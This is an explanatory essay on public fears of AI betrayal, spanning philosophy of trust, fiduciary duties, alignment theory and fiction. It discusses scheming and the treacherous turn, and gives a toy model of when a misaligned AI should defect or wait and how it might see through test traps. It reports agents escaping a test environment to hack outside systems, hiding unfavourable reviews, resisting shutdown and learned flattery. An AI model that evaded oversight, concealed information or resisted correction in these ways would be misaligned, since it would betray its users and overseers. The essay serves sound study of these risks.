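# Public fears that AI systems might betray the people who use them

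## What people fear when they fear betrayal by an AI

Public fear of betrayal by artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that an AI system will turn against the people who rely on it, either for its own ends or on behalf of someone else. People express this fear about both the chatbots that draft their letters and machines that might one day run armies, and they seldom say which they mean. In October 2026, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Alden, Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks on Interstate 35 around the clock. He then said, "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody," and added that he could not control where the technology went. The interview appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing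 too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Of Theusch's two worries, only *The Terminator* involves betrayal. Driverless trucks on the interstate would take away his living by doing exactly what their owners bought them for. In the film, people build a computer network for their own defence and it turns on all of humanity. Neither worry covers the case closest to most people's daily lives, in which someone relies on a system and finds that it has been working against her.

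### Three different fears

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to book her a hotel, and she arrives to find a damp room above a nightclub.

The assistant may simply have made a mistake that benefited nobody, such as confusing two hotels with similar names or taking a five-year-old review for a recent one.

People also fear that an assistant is serving someone else. It might recommend a hotel to a traveler because the hotel pays a commission to the company that makes the assistant, and the company has tuned its recommendations to favor that hotel. The assistant would then never mention a better, cheaper room two streets away. It could also serve a state, which could oblige the company to pass on where she is staying.

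Or the assistant was pursuing a goal of its own. Its developers trained it by rewarding completed bookings, and it now pursues them regardless of what the traveller wants. It processed the complaints about the noise, predicted that she would cancel if she saw them, and left them out, though neither she nor the company intended it to.

The fear of betrayal by an AI is hard to study because a person who complains that a chatbot betrayed her usually has only the outcome to go by. A traveller who ends up in a damp room after taking a chatbot's advice sees the same room whether the chatbot betrayed her or made a mistake.

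Ordinary usage distinguishes these cases. In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* (2022), the philosopher Rowland Stout illustrates the difference with a bank robbery. A getaway driver who fails to turn up with a fast car has let the gang down, but one who tells the police about the plan has betrayed them. The heist fails either way, and neither driver does what the gang trusted her to do, but only the one who goes to the police takes another side. The assistant that mixed up two hotels is like the driver who fails to turn up, while the assistant on commission seems much more like the one who goes to the police.

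An assistant that pursues its own goals is harder to classify. Stout ties loyalty to taking someone's side against a rival, and here there is no rival, only the machine's own goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* gives a wider account, in which self-interest can tempt a person into disloyalty even without a rival. Everyday speech seems to follow this wider account, since a carer who empties an old man's savings for her own benefit has betrayed him whether or not anyone else profited. The assistant's conduct would therefore also be a betrayal, provided that a machine can have goals and owe loyalty in the required sense, which philosophers dispute. The same encyclopedia entry repeats a sceptical comparison: a guard dog that goes after a burglar's steak has been inadequately trained and does not betray its owner. Someone who thinks of AI systems as badly trained dogs will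 regard the hidden hotel reviews as an error.

### Trust, reliance, betrayal and loyalty

Reliance means counting on something to work, with disappointment but no sense of wrong if it fails. People rely on alarm clocks, to take the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, and a broken clock disappoints its owner without betraying her. Trust is relying on someone in a way that leaves one ready to feel betrayed if that person fails to come through. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". (Stout makes much of her middle term. A goalkeeper whose defender misses the ball has trusted him and feels let down, he points out, but hardly betrayed.)

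Betrayal is the violation of trust by the trusted party, as distinct from error or bad luck. Loyalty is acting for the person one serves when one's own interest, or a third party's, points elsewhere, so it can't be observed while those interests coincide. A traveller could make a hundred satisfactory bookings through an AI assistant in which the best hotel for her was also the most profitable one for the company behind the assistant. She would learn a good deal about the assistant's competence, but not whether it would put her interests first if they conflicted with the company's.

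In the encyclopedia's account, trusting people also means relying on them to be both able and willing to do something. Error is a failure of competence, while serving an advertiser or a goal left over from training is a failure of something like willingness. Making the system more capable does not fix the second kind of failure, since a very capable assistant on commission would be better at steering the traveller to the wrong hotel. The encyclopedia also suggests that past a certain point, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them, so a user who verifies every booking relies on the assistant but hardly trusts it.

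Researchers who study machines often use "trust" more loosely. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Oksanen, Savela and colleagues, 2020) cites an influential definition from work on automation, which doesn't mention betrayal: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver can have that attitude towards a satellite navigation unit, and a high "trust" score may reflect only her confidence that it works. The paper also explains why that confidence might not be enough with AI. People trusted older, simpler machines because they worked as expected. An intelligent machine also raises questions like those one asks about a new employee, such as who programmed it, what it has learned from people, and whether its purposes are good or bad.

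### The researchers' terms

In AI safety research, misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its developers or users intended. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds mistakes and a large residual class of structural risks. It expects severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing and safety engineering deal with mistakes fairly well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions.

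The hidden reviews are a small case of misalignment and the muddled hotel names are a mistake. The commission is harder to classify, because an assistant that favours the paying hotel is aligned with its developer's intentions and misaligned with its user's. One could call it misuse, but then the misuser is the company that sells the product. The short definition of alignment in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is about making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, does not specify whose intentions count. That may be what matters most to members of the public. Most Americans express little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, according to Gallup (2026), and better alignment with what those businesses want would presumably not reassure them.

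Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a related argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* about AGI, by which they mean future AI agents with general intelligence. They argue that a misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but that an aligned one creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by the people it obeys. Many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, in their view, though they think a way out exists in principle. A system that reliably follows orders is loyal to whoever gives them, and not necessarily to anyone else, so other people have reason to ask who gives the orders.

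An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with tools and limited supervision. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions agents creating files, taking actions on the web and handing tasks to other agents. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, but an agent can also make payments, delete data and write to strangers in the user's name, so each of the feared betrayals could happen in more ways. Agents also make the theoretical worry about scheming more pressing. A scheming AI system hides its real goals and behaves well in order to gain later freedom to pursue them.

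Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could in principle cover a brief failure of a single product. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* requires systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it, which can happen without betrayal. An AI can also betray someone who still has control over it. The traveller, for example, can delete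 the assistant that earns commission whenever she likes, provided she finds out about the commission.

Existential risk, the most severe of these dangers, is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Either a loss of control or misuse could in theory become an existential risk.

### Fear for oneself and fear for humanity

A person can fear that an AI will betray them as a user without fearing that AI will betray humanity, and vice versa. A woman may type her medical history into a chatbot without hesitation and still expect machines to end civilisation. Her neighbour may regard talk of extinction as science fiction and still refuse to let an AI access his bank account. He fears a product that already exists and can decline to use it, whereas declining to use the systems she fears, which may not exist yet, would not protect her.

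Many studies measure only fear for humanity. They ask about extinction or about human control of AI in general, so a worried answer does not reveal what the respondent thinks of the assistant on her own phone. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is more helpful because Pew asked separately about AI's impact on respondents and on society. On both questions, more adults expected a negative impact than a positive one. But "impact" covers much more than betrayal. Theusch's lost job would count as a negative impact on him, though he would suffer it as a worker and not as a user. Pew also found that roughly one adult in four uses chatbots every day. Heavy use alongside deep scepticism could mean that people fear for society more than for themselves, or that they rely on these tools without trusting them, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

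### Why 2026 matters

In 2026, developers disclosed that their own agents had entered outside systems without permission. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI acknowledged in July that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online community for AI developers. She adds that agents from major technology firms had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies. If the OpenAI agents betrayed anyone, it was the engineers who ran them, since Hugging Face had never relied on the agents.

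In late September the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked Americans how important it was for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about eight in ten answered "extremely" or "very". The question was directly about control, but it concerned what the government should do, so a respondent who thought a loss of control very unlikely could give the same answer as one who expected it next year.

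### What each kind of evidence can answer

Philosophers can work out what would have to be true of a machine for "disloyal" to be the right word for it. Stories and news coverage supply images of such machines, including Theusch's killer robots. Researchers who classify those texts learn what audiences have encountered, but not what they believe. Polls measure how many people hold a fear, although respondents can only choose among the answers offered. Interviews and free-text replies better show what people have in mind when they choose. Researchers have put the same questions to AI experts and the general public in a few surveys, which can show whether the two groups worry about the same things.

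Behaviour in economists' games also provides evidence. Players stake money on a partner that may be a person or a machine, and their choices give some indication of whether they treat a machine's failure as betrayal or as bad luck. Experiments that vary the wording or the story readers see can identify what makes the fear grow or shrink. Recorded cases bear on whether anything like what people fear has happened, which opinion surveys cannot settle. These cases range from users who felt that a chatbot had turned on them to agents that broke into other people's systems.

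## Whether a machine can be disloyal: the theoretical arguments

Many philosophers who write about trust hold that a machine cannot betray anyone, because betrayal requires motives or commitments and machines have neither. Legal scholars have been more interested in what the company behind the machine owes the people who depend on its product. Alignment researchers ask whether training could give a system goals that set it against its users. Even if machines cannot betray anyone, people can still have reason to worry about how the company treats them and what goals training produces.

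### The case that machines can only disappoint

Put as premises and a conclusion, the philosophical argument is short.

1. Trust differs from reliance in that trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment.
2. Only a party with motives towards a person, or commitments to her, can betray her.
3. Machines have no such motives or commitments.
4. People can therefore rely on machines but cannot trust them, and machines cannot betray people.

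In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by what a person counts on. Someone who trusts another person counts on his good will, while someone who counts only on his habits, fear or greed merely relies on him. After a poisoning scare, people in a food shop may stop trusting their fellow customers and rely instead on those customers' fear of the new security guards. Baier's other example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

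Richard Holton, in *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), looked instead at the attitude of the person who trusts. He treated readiness to feel betrayed as the mark of trust, and noted that people don't feel betrayed when a machine fails. Holton also challenged the good-will account with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will to get her money, but he doesn't trust her. Other critics point out that people trust strangers without assuming good will, perhaps assuming only that the stranger is committed to common decency. That is why the argument includes commitments as well as motives. A ladder has no motives toward the person standing on it and has made no commitment to hold her.

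*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) defines betrayal as requiring both the pursuit of self-interest and an intention to harm. This seems too strict. A man who tells the police that his friend has a kidnapped politician in the basement has violated the friend's trust, and the friend may well feel betrayed, even if the man gained nothing and wished him no harm. Baier herself requires less, since on her account a person who trusts is vulnerable to a mere lack of good will.

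The kidnapping example comes from Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), which applies the argument to AI at length. Ryan defines trusting someone to do a thing as being confident that he will do it, believing him competent, being vulnerable to him, being open to feeling betrayed if he fails, and thinking that he acts from good will or from a commitment to the relationship. AI can satisfy the first three conditions. In Ryan's view it fails the other two, because it feels nothing about being counted on and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. Some theorists call it trust whenever someone predicts that another party will deliver. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, and borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears the law. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but if they know his reasons they don't trust him. He can then disappoint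 them but not betray them.

Ryan also retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Herman Tavani. A man rushing his wife to hospital orders his robot chauffeur to drive through a red light. The robot refuses, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani grants that the man would feel let down, but thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative.

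The weakest step in Ryan's argument concerns whether a person may *feel* betrayed, which depends on the person and can't be settled by facts about the machine. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, quotes older adults who had lived with a rabbit-shaped robot during a research study. One missed "him" for the first couple of days after the study ended, and another had trusted the robot only "when it believed me". Experimenters have since used games played for money to test whether people treat machines as capable of betrayal. Even if people do, Ryan can still say that they are mistaken. But Ryan's argument is about what machines are capable of, so we can learn very little from it about what people will fear.

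Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. The assistants of 2026 do many unrelated tasks, but being able to do more tasks doesn't make a system care about any of them. Greater capability alone therefore doesn't invalidate the part of the argument about feelings.

### The reply from ordinary speech

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, base trustworthiness on a thing's function rather than on good will. A human heart has the function of pumping blood, so there are facts about how it should beat. An AI system that reads scans for tumours also has a function, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what that function requires.

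Critics objected that this would allow machines to betray people. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, answer partly by appealing to how people talk. In their example, a woman says she trusts her own car, which is nearly new and well maintained, and distrusts her neighbour's, which hasn't passed a safety test in years. If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and cars cannot betray, then she is wrong about both cars, and so is nearly everyone who talks this way about machines. Philosophers who hold this view must explain how such a widespread mistake arose, and Kelp and Simion count that against the view.

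Talk of machines betraying people may be easy to explain. People also call ice treacherous and engines stubborn, and explaining that takes no elaborate theory. Perhaps "trust" in everyday English sometimes just means "rely on", as it does in much research on automation.

Kelp and Simion's other argument is harder to dismiss. It uses the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a man who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they would have no right to feel betrayed if he didn't, because he doesn't owe them sandwiches. Trust involves holding someone to what we expect of him. Kelp and Simion point out that people hold machines to things as well. A passenger who says a self-driving car *ought* to brake for a child is stating a requirement, not a prediction. If betrayal is the violation of that sort of expectation, machines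 can betray.

Yet by the same reasoning a failing heart betrays the patient, and most people would take that as a figure of speech. A driver whose brakes fail thinks they should have worked, but she complains to the manufacturer. So people can hold a machine to a standard without thinking that the machine itself has wronged them.

J. Adam Carter raised a harder case for the function account, YouTube's recommender system. Suppose its function is to keep people watching, and it does this very well by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it is then trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. The reply is consistent but does little to reassure users. By the same reasoning, the hotel assistant on commission would be trustworthy when it comes to filling the rooms of the hotel that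 pays the commission. The traveller wants to know whether the assistant is working for her, and if a machine's obligations come from its function, the answer depends on whoever chose that function.

Each side has a valid practical concern. Ryan worries that a company could call its product trustworthy and then blame the product when it does harm. He says it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because its vehicle had made the decision. Kelp and Simion worry that patients who are told they cannot trust an AI system may also refuse to rely on it, even though some systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do.

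Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, proposes as a compromise that the technology must be reliable and the people and institutions around it must be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine in it works. This is a fair objection to treating good will as a guarantee, but Song's proposal at least directs suspicion towards parties who can have motives. Sweeney discusses a story by Jonathan Tallant that illustrates the same shift. A five-year-old called Wiley believes that his blackboard is writing messages to him, when his sister is tricking him. He is right to be angry when he finds out, but he blames and resents the blackboard instead of his sister.

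### Loyalty as a legal duty

Lawyers have long experience with people in the sister's position, who control something that another person depends on. A fiduciary is someone who exercises judgement over matters central to another person's welfare when that person cannot adequately protect herself. Trustees are the standard case, and doctors and lawyers owe similar duties. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, lists what a fiduciary owes:

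- loyalty, which means acting in the client's interests and not putting her own or a third party's interests above them;
- care, which means bringing informed judgement to the client's affairs and finding out what she could reasonably know;
- good faith, which means using her powers only for purposes that fit the relationship;
- candour, which means telling the client the facts that the client needs in order to protect herself.

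The legal duty of loyalty is stricter than the everyday kind. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds. If the hotel paying the commission is also the best one for the traveller, she has lost nothing and few people would say that anyone had betrayed her, but a fiduciary who took that commission would still have done wrong. This strictness is sensible because loyalty is hard to see while interests coincide, so the law prohibits the conflict of interest whether or not it leads to bad advice.

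Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) observed in *AI loyalty* that nothing required AI systems to serve their users' best interests as a doctor or lawyer must. Lange argues that developers should count as fiduciaries if people use their assistants over weeks and months. Control over someone's interests isn't enough to establish this, since employers have plenty of control over their staff without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. Lange finds that undertaking in the product's design, because an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned invites the user to depend on it. Fiduciary law can hold a party to an implied promise even where the contract disclaims it.

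Aguirre and colleagues call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, discloses those that remain, and puts the user first. They say designers should remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the maker money, and let users or auditors inspect the goals that the system is pursuing. They consider disclosure alone inadequate because companies either bury the warning in the terms of use or repeat it so often that users click past it. They would rather change how the company earns its money, for example by selling subscriptions or including the assistant in the price of a phone, so that its income depends on whether people use the assistant and not on what it recommends.

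That would remove the hotel's commission, but it might not remove every conflict, because a subscription company needs its customers to renew. Lange is wary of this incentive. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the assistant learns to flatter. A developer who profits from keeping users engaged has another reason to leave the flattery in. Fiduciary doctrine would require such a company to eliminate the conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the conflicted activity if it can do neither. Lange suspects that neutralising the conflict is harder here than in finance, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a commercial assistant may have learned to give advice by being trained on the same measure that makes the company money.

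Loyalty to users can also harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has double-booked his wedding anniversary and a dinner with the secretary-general, and his devoted assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They answer that a loyal assistant would reflect the man's own manners and values, including his regard for others, but they admit that this does not solve the problem when users have no such regard.

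Other proposals concern data more than advice. Jack Balkin suggested treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), argued that firms holding people's data should owe them loyalty, and so should not use the data or design products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. This duty would cover an assistant that inferred from the traveller's messages that she was tired and in a hurry, and then showed her more expensive rooms. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that companies that depend on advertising have a built-in conflict of interest, that nobody could enforce such a duty across so many users, and that the dignified label might forestall stronger measures. Lange tries to avoid these objections by covering only assistants that people use over long periods,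 though many of those now belong to the same large companies.

These proposals apply even if the machine wants nothing, because the company has the competing interest, makes the implied promise and designs the product. Ryan's argument therefore should not reassure anyone who fears that an assistant is secretly working for someone else.

### How a system could acquire a goal of its own

Aguirre and colleagues expect a loyal AI to be even more loyal than a human professional, because a lawyer has interests of her own, such as her salary and pride, and an AI presumably has none. Many alignment researchers would not assume this. In their argument, a system has a goal if it reliably selects actions that bring about some outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

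During training, developers score a system's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores don't measure why the system behaves as it does. A travel assistant that aims to satisfy travellers may earn the same scores as one that aims to complete bookings, as long as satisfied travellers are the ones who book. *Beyond the algorithm* notes that Simion and Kelp derive an AI's functions both from its designer's intentions and from its history of successful performance. In a trained system, these two sources can imply different functions. The travel assistant's designers intended it to help travellers, but the behaviour that succeeded in training was closing the sale.

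Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed a simple version of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent could still play the game as skillfully as before, but nothing in its training had separated "get the coin" from "go right".

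Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and a system can do little towards its current goal once someone has switched it off or given it a different one. A system might therefore resist shutdown without anything like a fear of death.

If these arguments apply to a system that understands its own situation, it has a reason to behave well while it is weak. Open resistance would fail and its developers would retrain it, while good behavior keeps it running. Bostrom called what might follow a "treacherous turn", in which the system cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to succeed. He argued that testing it in a sealed environment would not help much, because a system trying to get out would have good reason to behave well inside.

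Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the idea at length. To scheme, a system must understand that it is in training, have a goal that reaches beyond the present task, and perform well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of this outcome at about 25 per cent, assuming that developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. This figure is his judgement rather than a measurement, and it is high enough to matter even though he thought scheming less likely than not.

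### When defection pays

Good behaviour is poor evidence of loyalty, because a misaligned system may also comply while defection is unlikely to succeed. Suppose that, measured by such a system's own goal, continuing to comply is worth 10, defecting successfully is worth 100, and trying to defect and failing is worth 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth 100*p* on average, which exceeds 10 only when *p* is greater than 0.1. The system therefore complies at a 5 per cent chance of success, when an attempt is worth 5, but defects at 20 per cent, when it is worth 20.

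More generally, if compliance is worth *C*, success *S* and failure *F*, defection pays once *p* exceeds (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*). The threshold moves a good deal with the stakes:

| Compliance | Success | Failure | Defects once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100 | −90 | about 0.53 |

Developers could raise the threshold by making compliance more rewarding, or failure worse, by the system's own standards. A patient system might also hold back when its chance of success is above the threshold. If it has a 15 per cent chance today and expects 60 per cent next year, it does better to wait, unless its developers are likely to replace it first.

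An aligned system complies because it shares the observer's goal, while a misaligned one complies because its chance of success is below 0.1. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is misaligned. A thousand days of perfect service, all below that threshold, should not change her estimate, because both kinds of system would have served her equally well. The traveller with her hundred satisfactory bookings was in much the same position.

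A test can distinguish a misaligned system from an aligned one only if the misaligned system believes that a betrayal could succeed. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and an observer tests it by leaving a door apparently unlocked. A misaligned system would see through the trap half the time and otherwise try the door. If the system leaves the door alone, the probability that it is misaligned drops to about 11 per cent. (Of every 100 such systems, the 80 aligned ones and 10 of the 20 misaligned ones leave the door alone, so 10 of those 90 are misaligned.) Repeating the test may add little, since a system that recognised one trap will probably recognise similar ones.

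Aguirre and colleagues suggest that everyday assistants could be a proving ground for alignment, because huge numbers of users will find the faults and complain while the stakes are low. That should work well for errors such as muddled hotel names, and may work for hidden commissions, but it would not expose a system that was behaving well only because the stakes were low.

### Objections to the scheming argument

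The calculation assumes that the system has one stable goal, across users and tasks, by which success is worth ten times as much as compliance. Trained systems may not have such a goal. They may be bundles of habits triggered by different prompts, with no fixed values of 10 and 100 to compare. Or their goals may not extend beyond the current task. An assistant that aims only to complete today's booking gains nothing by waiting until next year. It could still hide the bad reviews, so it could be misaligned without being a schemer.

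Defenders of the argument reply that a system doesn't need to be perfectly consistent to be dangerous, any more than an embezzler does. They add that companies want agents that can carry out long projects without supervision, and will train them to persist. This seems right, but the scheming argument depends on systems having something close to a goal that outlasts every project, and persisting with a month-long project falls some way short of that.

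A separate doubt is whether training would produce such goals even if it could. One argument for expecting schemers is that many goals would give a system reason to play along in training, and only a few of them are the goals its developers meant. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this reasoning in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). By the same logic, they pointed out, neural networks should fail on new data, because the great majority of functions that fit the training examples go wrong elsewhere. In practice, the networks often do well. Training evidently favours some solutions heavily over others, and counting the possibilities doesn't reveal which.

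The objection seriously weakens any argument that treats every possible goal as equally likely. Carlsmith argues more loosely that the variety of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to give it substantial weight, and he doesn't claim to know the odds. He also lists considerations against scheming. It takes extra reasoning, which training may penalise as wasted effort, and playing along may not protect a system's goal from being changed by further training. The coin experiment shows that training can instil the wrong goal, but it doesn't settle whether a system would scheme, because the agent hid nothing.

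Critics may also object that the argument cannot be refuted, since bad behaviour would support it and good behaviour would not count against it. That would be a serious fault if behaviour under supervision were the only evidence. However, a system acts on its own estimate of *p*, and a weak system should sometimes misjudge it, act too early and get caught. Researchers can also set better traps or examine a system's internal workings for signs of concealment. If thorough searches of this kind kept finding nothing, that would be evidence against scheming. The question is already partly empirical, because models have acted against their operators in tests.

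### Changing sides and never having been on yours

An AI can make a treacherous turn without changing its loyalties. The getaway driver who went to the police had served the gang loyally for years before she changed sides, so it makes sense to ask what changed her mind. An undercover officer who took the same job would have been working for the police from the start, though the gang would feel betrayed by her too. A schemer resembles the officer, so investigators would be misled if they asked what made it turn. They would need to look at how it acquired its goal in training.

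Bostrom describes a system whose developers give it the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and the more capable it becomes, the happier he is. Eventually it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. The system has hidden nothing and its goal has never changed, but being useful and pleasant is no longer its best way to achieve that goal.

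An AI system can also literally change sides, without any secret plan, if its developer retrains it. Lange would require developers to justify major revisions in terms of the relationship that users have already invested in, and to warn users in advance. Without such a rule, an assistant that has worked honestly for the traveller for three years could start working for a hotel chain after an update, with the same name and friendly voice.

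## Stories and news: what studies of texts show

Far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read Bostrom or Carlsmith. For more than two centuries, writers have imagined creations that turn on their makers. Some of their explanations for why this happens resemble the alignment researchers' arguments, while others put most of the blame on the makers.

### Why the servant rebels

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons him within hours because he can't bear the sight of him. The creature learns to speak by spying on a poor family and hopes they will take him in, but they drive him away. He begins to kill people Victor loves, and kills again after Victor destroys the female companion he had promised to make for him. The creature was never a servant and nobody had relied on him, so he had no trust to violate.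 If anyone in the novel commits a betrayal, it is Victor, who broke his word to someone wholly dependent on him.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh. A company sells them as cheap workers, governments buy them as soldiers, and the factory sends defective ones to a stamping mill. A visitor who pities them persuades one of the company's scientists to make them more like people. The altered robots lead a revolt that kills every human except one builder, who works with his hands as the robots do. The robots are victims who never agreed to serve anyone. Few people would say a slave who rises against his owner has betrayed him, so it is doubtful whether these robots betray theirs.

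Isaac Asimov was tired of this plot and named the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". In "Robbie" (1940), a mother sends away her daughter's devoted robot nursemaid because she distrusts it, and the robot later saves the girl's life. Asimov's robots must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing, must obey orders unless this breaks the first law, and must protect themselves unless this breaks either of the other two. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a research station has some robots built without the clause about doing nothing, for the convenience of its staff, whom ordinary robots keep dragging away from mild radiation. An irritated physicist carelessly tells one of the altered robots to get lost. It obeys by hiding among dozens of identical robots, and when an investigator exposes it, it moves to attack her. Kanta Dihal calls the laws a storytelling device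 in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), betrays his crew, but he is more like an employee with contradictory orders than a villain. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working. The two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting him, and he reads their lips. He then kills one of them, along with three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the other back into the ship. A recorded briefing near the end reveals that the people who sent the two astronauts on the voyage had told HAL its real purpose but hidden it from them. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the script with Kubrick, explained in his novels that HAL malfunctioned because his designers had built him to report the truth and his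 superiors ordered him to conceal it.

Of these stories, *The Terminator* (1984) is the clearest case of betrayal. A soldier from the future explains that America's defence computers were "trusted to run it all" until the network decided that everyone was a threat, not only the enemy. The 1991 sequel adds that the network fought back after its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. Bostrom later argued that a system with almost any goal might do the same. The killer robot of the title, however, is loyal to the network that sent it.

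### Cave and Dihal's four pairs

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
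| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

In their account, the question of control connects each hope to its fear. The easiest pair to follow is the hope for dominance and the fear of an uprising. Anyone who wants power over others needs a machine that can defeat determined opponents, and such a machine would be very hard to stop if it turned on its owner. In *The Terminator*, the computer was connected to America's missiles because it was powerful enough to be useful against enemies, and that same power let it start the war.

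Of the four fears, only uprising requires a machine to disobey and turn on the people it served. Theusch's worry about self-driving trucks is a fear of obsolescence, and the worry about robots is a fear of uprising.

The hotel assistant on commission does not clearly fit the scheme. The company behind it has gained some of the power over others that the hope of dominance is about, including power over the traveller. The assistant is obeying the company, so the traveller has no uprising to fear, and stories about rebellion are a poor guide to this kind of betrayal.

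Other researchers have used the scheme. *Scary Robots* turned the hopes and fears into eight claims for a survey, and *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* turned them into a coding tool for newspapers in Britain, the United States, China and India. The original survey of 300 works shows which ideas recur but not how many people each idea reached, since a few films have had more viewers than most novels have had readers.

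### How often the news mentions loss of control

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured this fear in the *New York Times*. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots from the more than 3 million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its outlook from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it. One concern was loss of control, which the researchers illustrated with the film *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the network in *The Terminator*.

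Loss of control came up only 231 times in the thirty years, but the share of AI articles that mentioned it more than tripled from its 1980s level. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period.

Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if at least one of its three readers had marked the concern. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it counted were errors. Requiring two readers to agree removed the errors but lost about 40 per cent of the genuine cases. The 231 mentions therefore probably include some errors, but these could explain the rise only if they had become more common over time.

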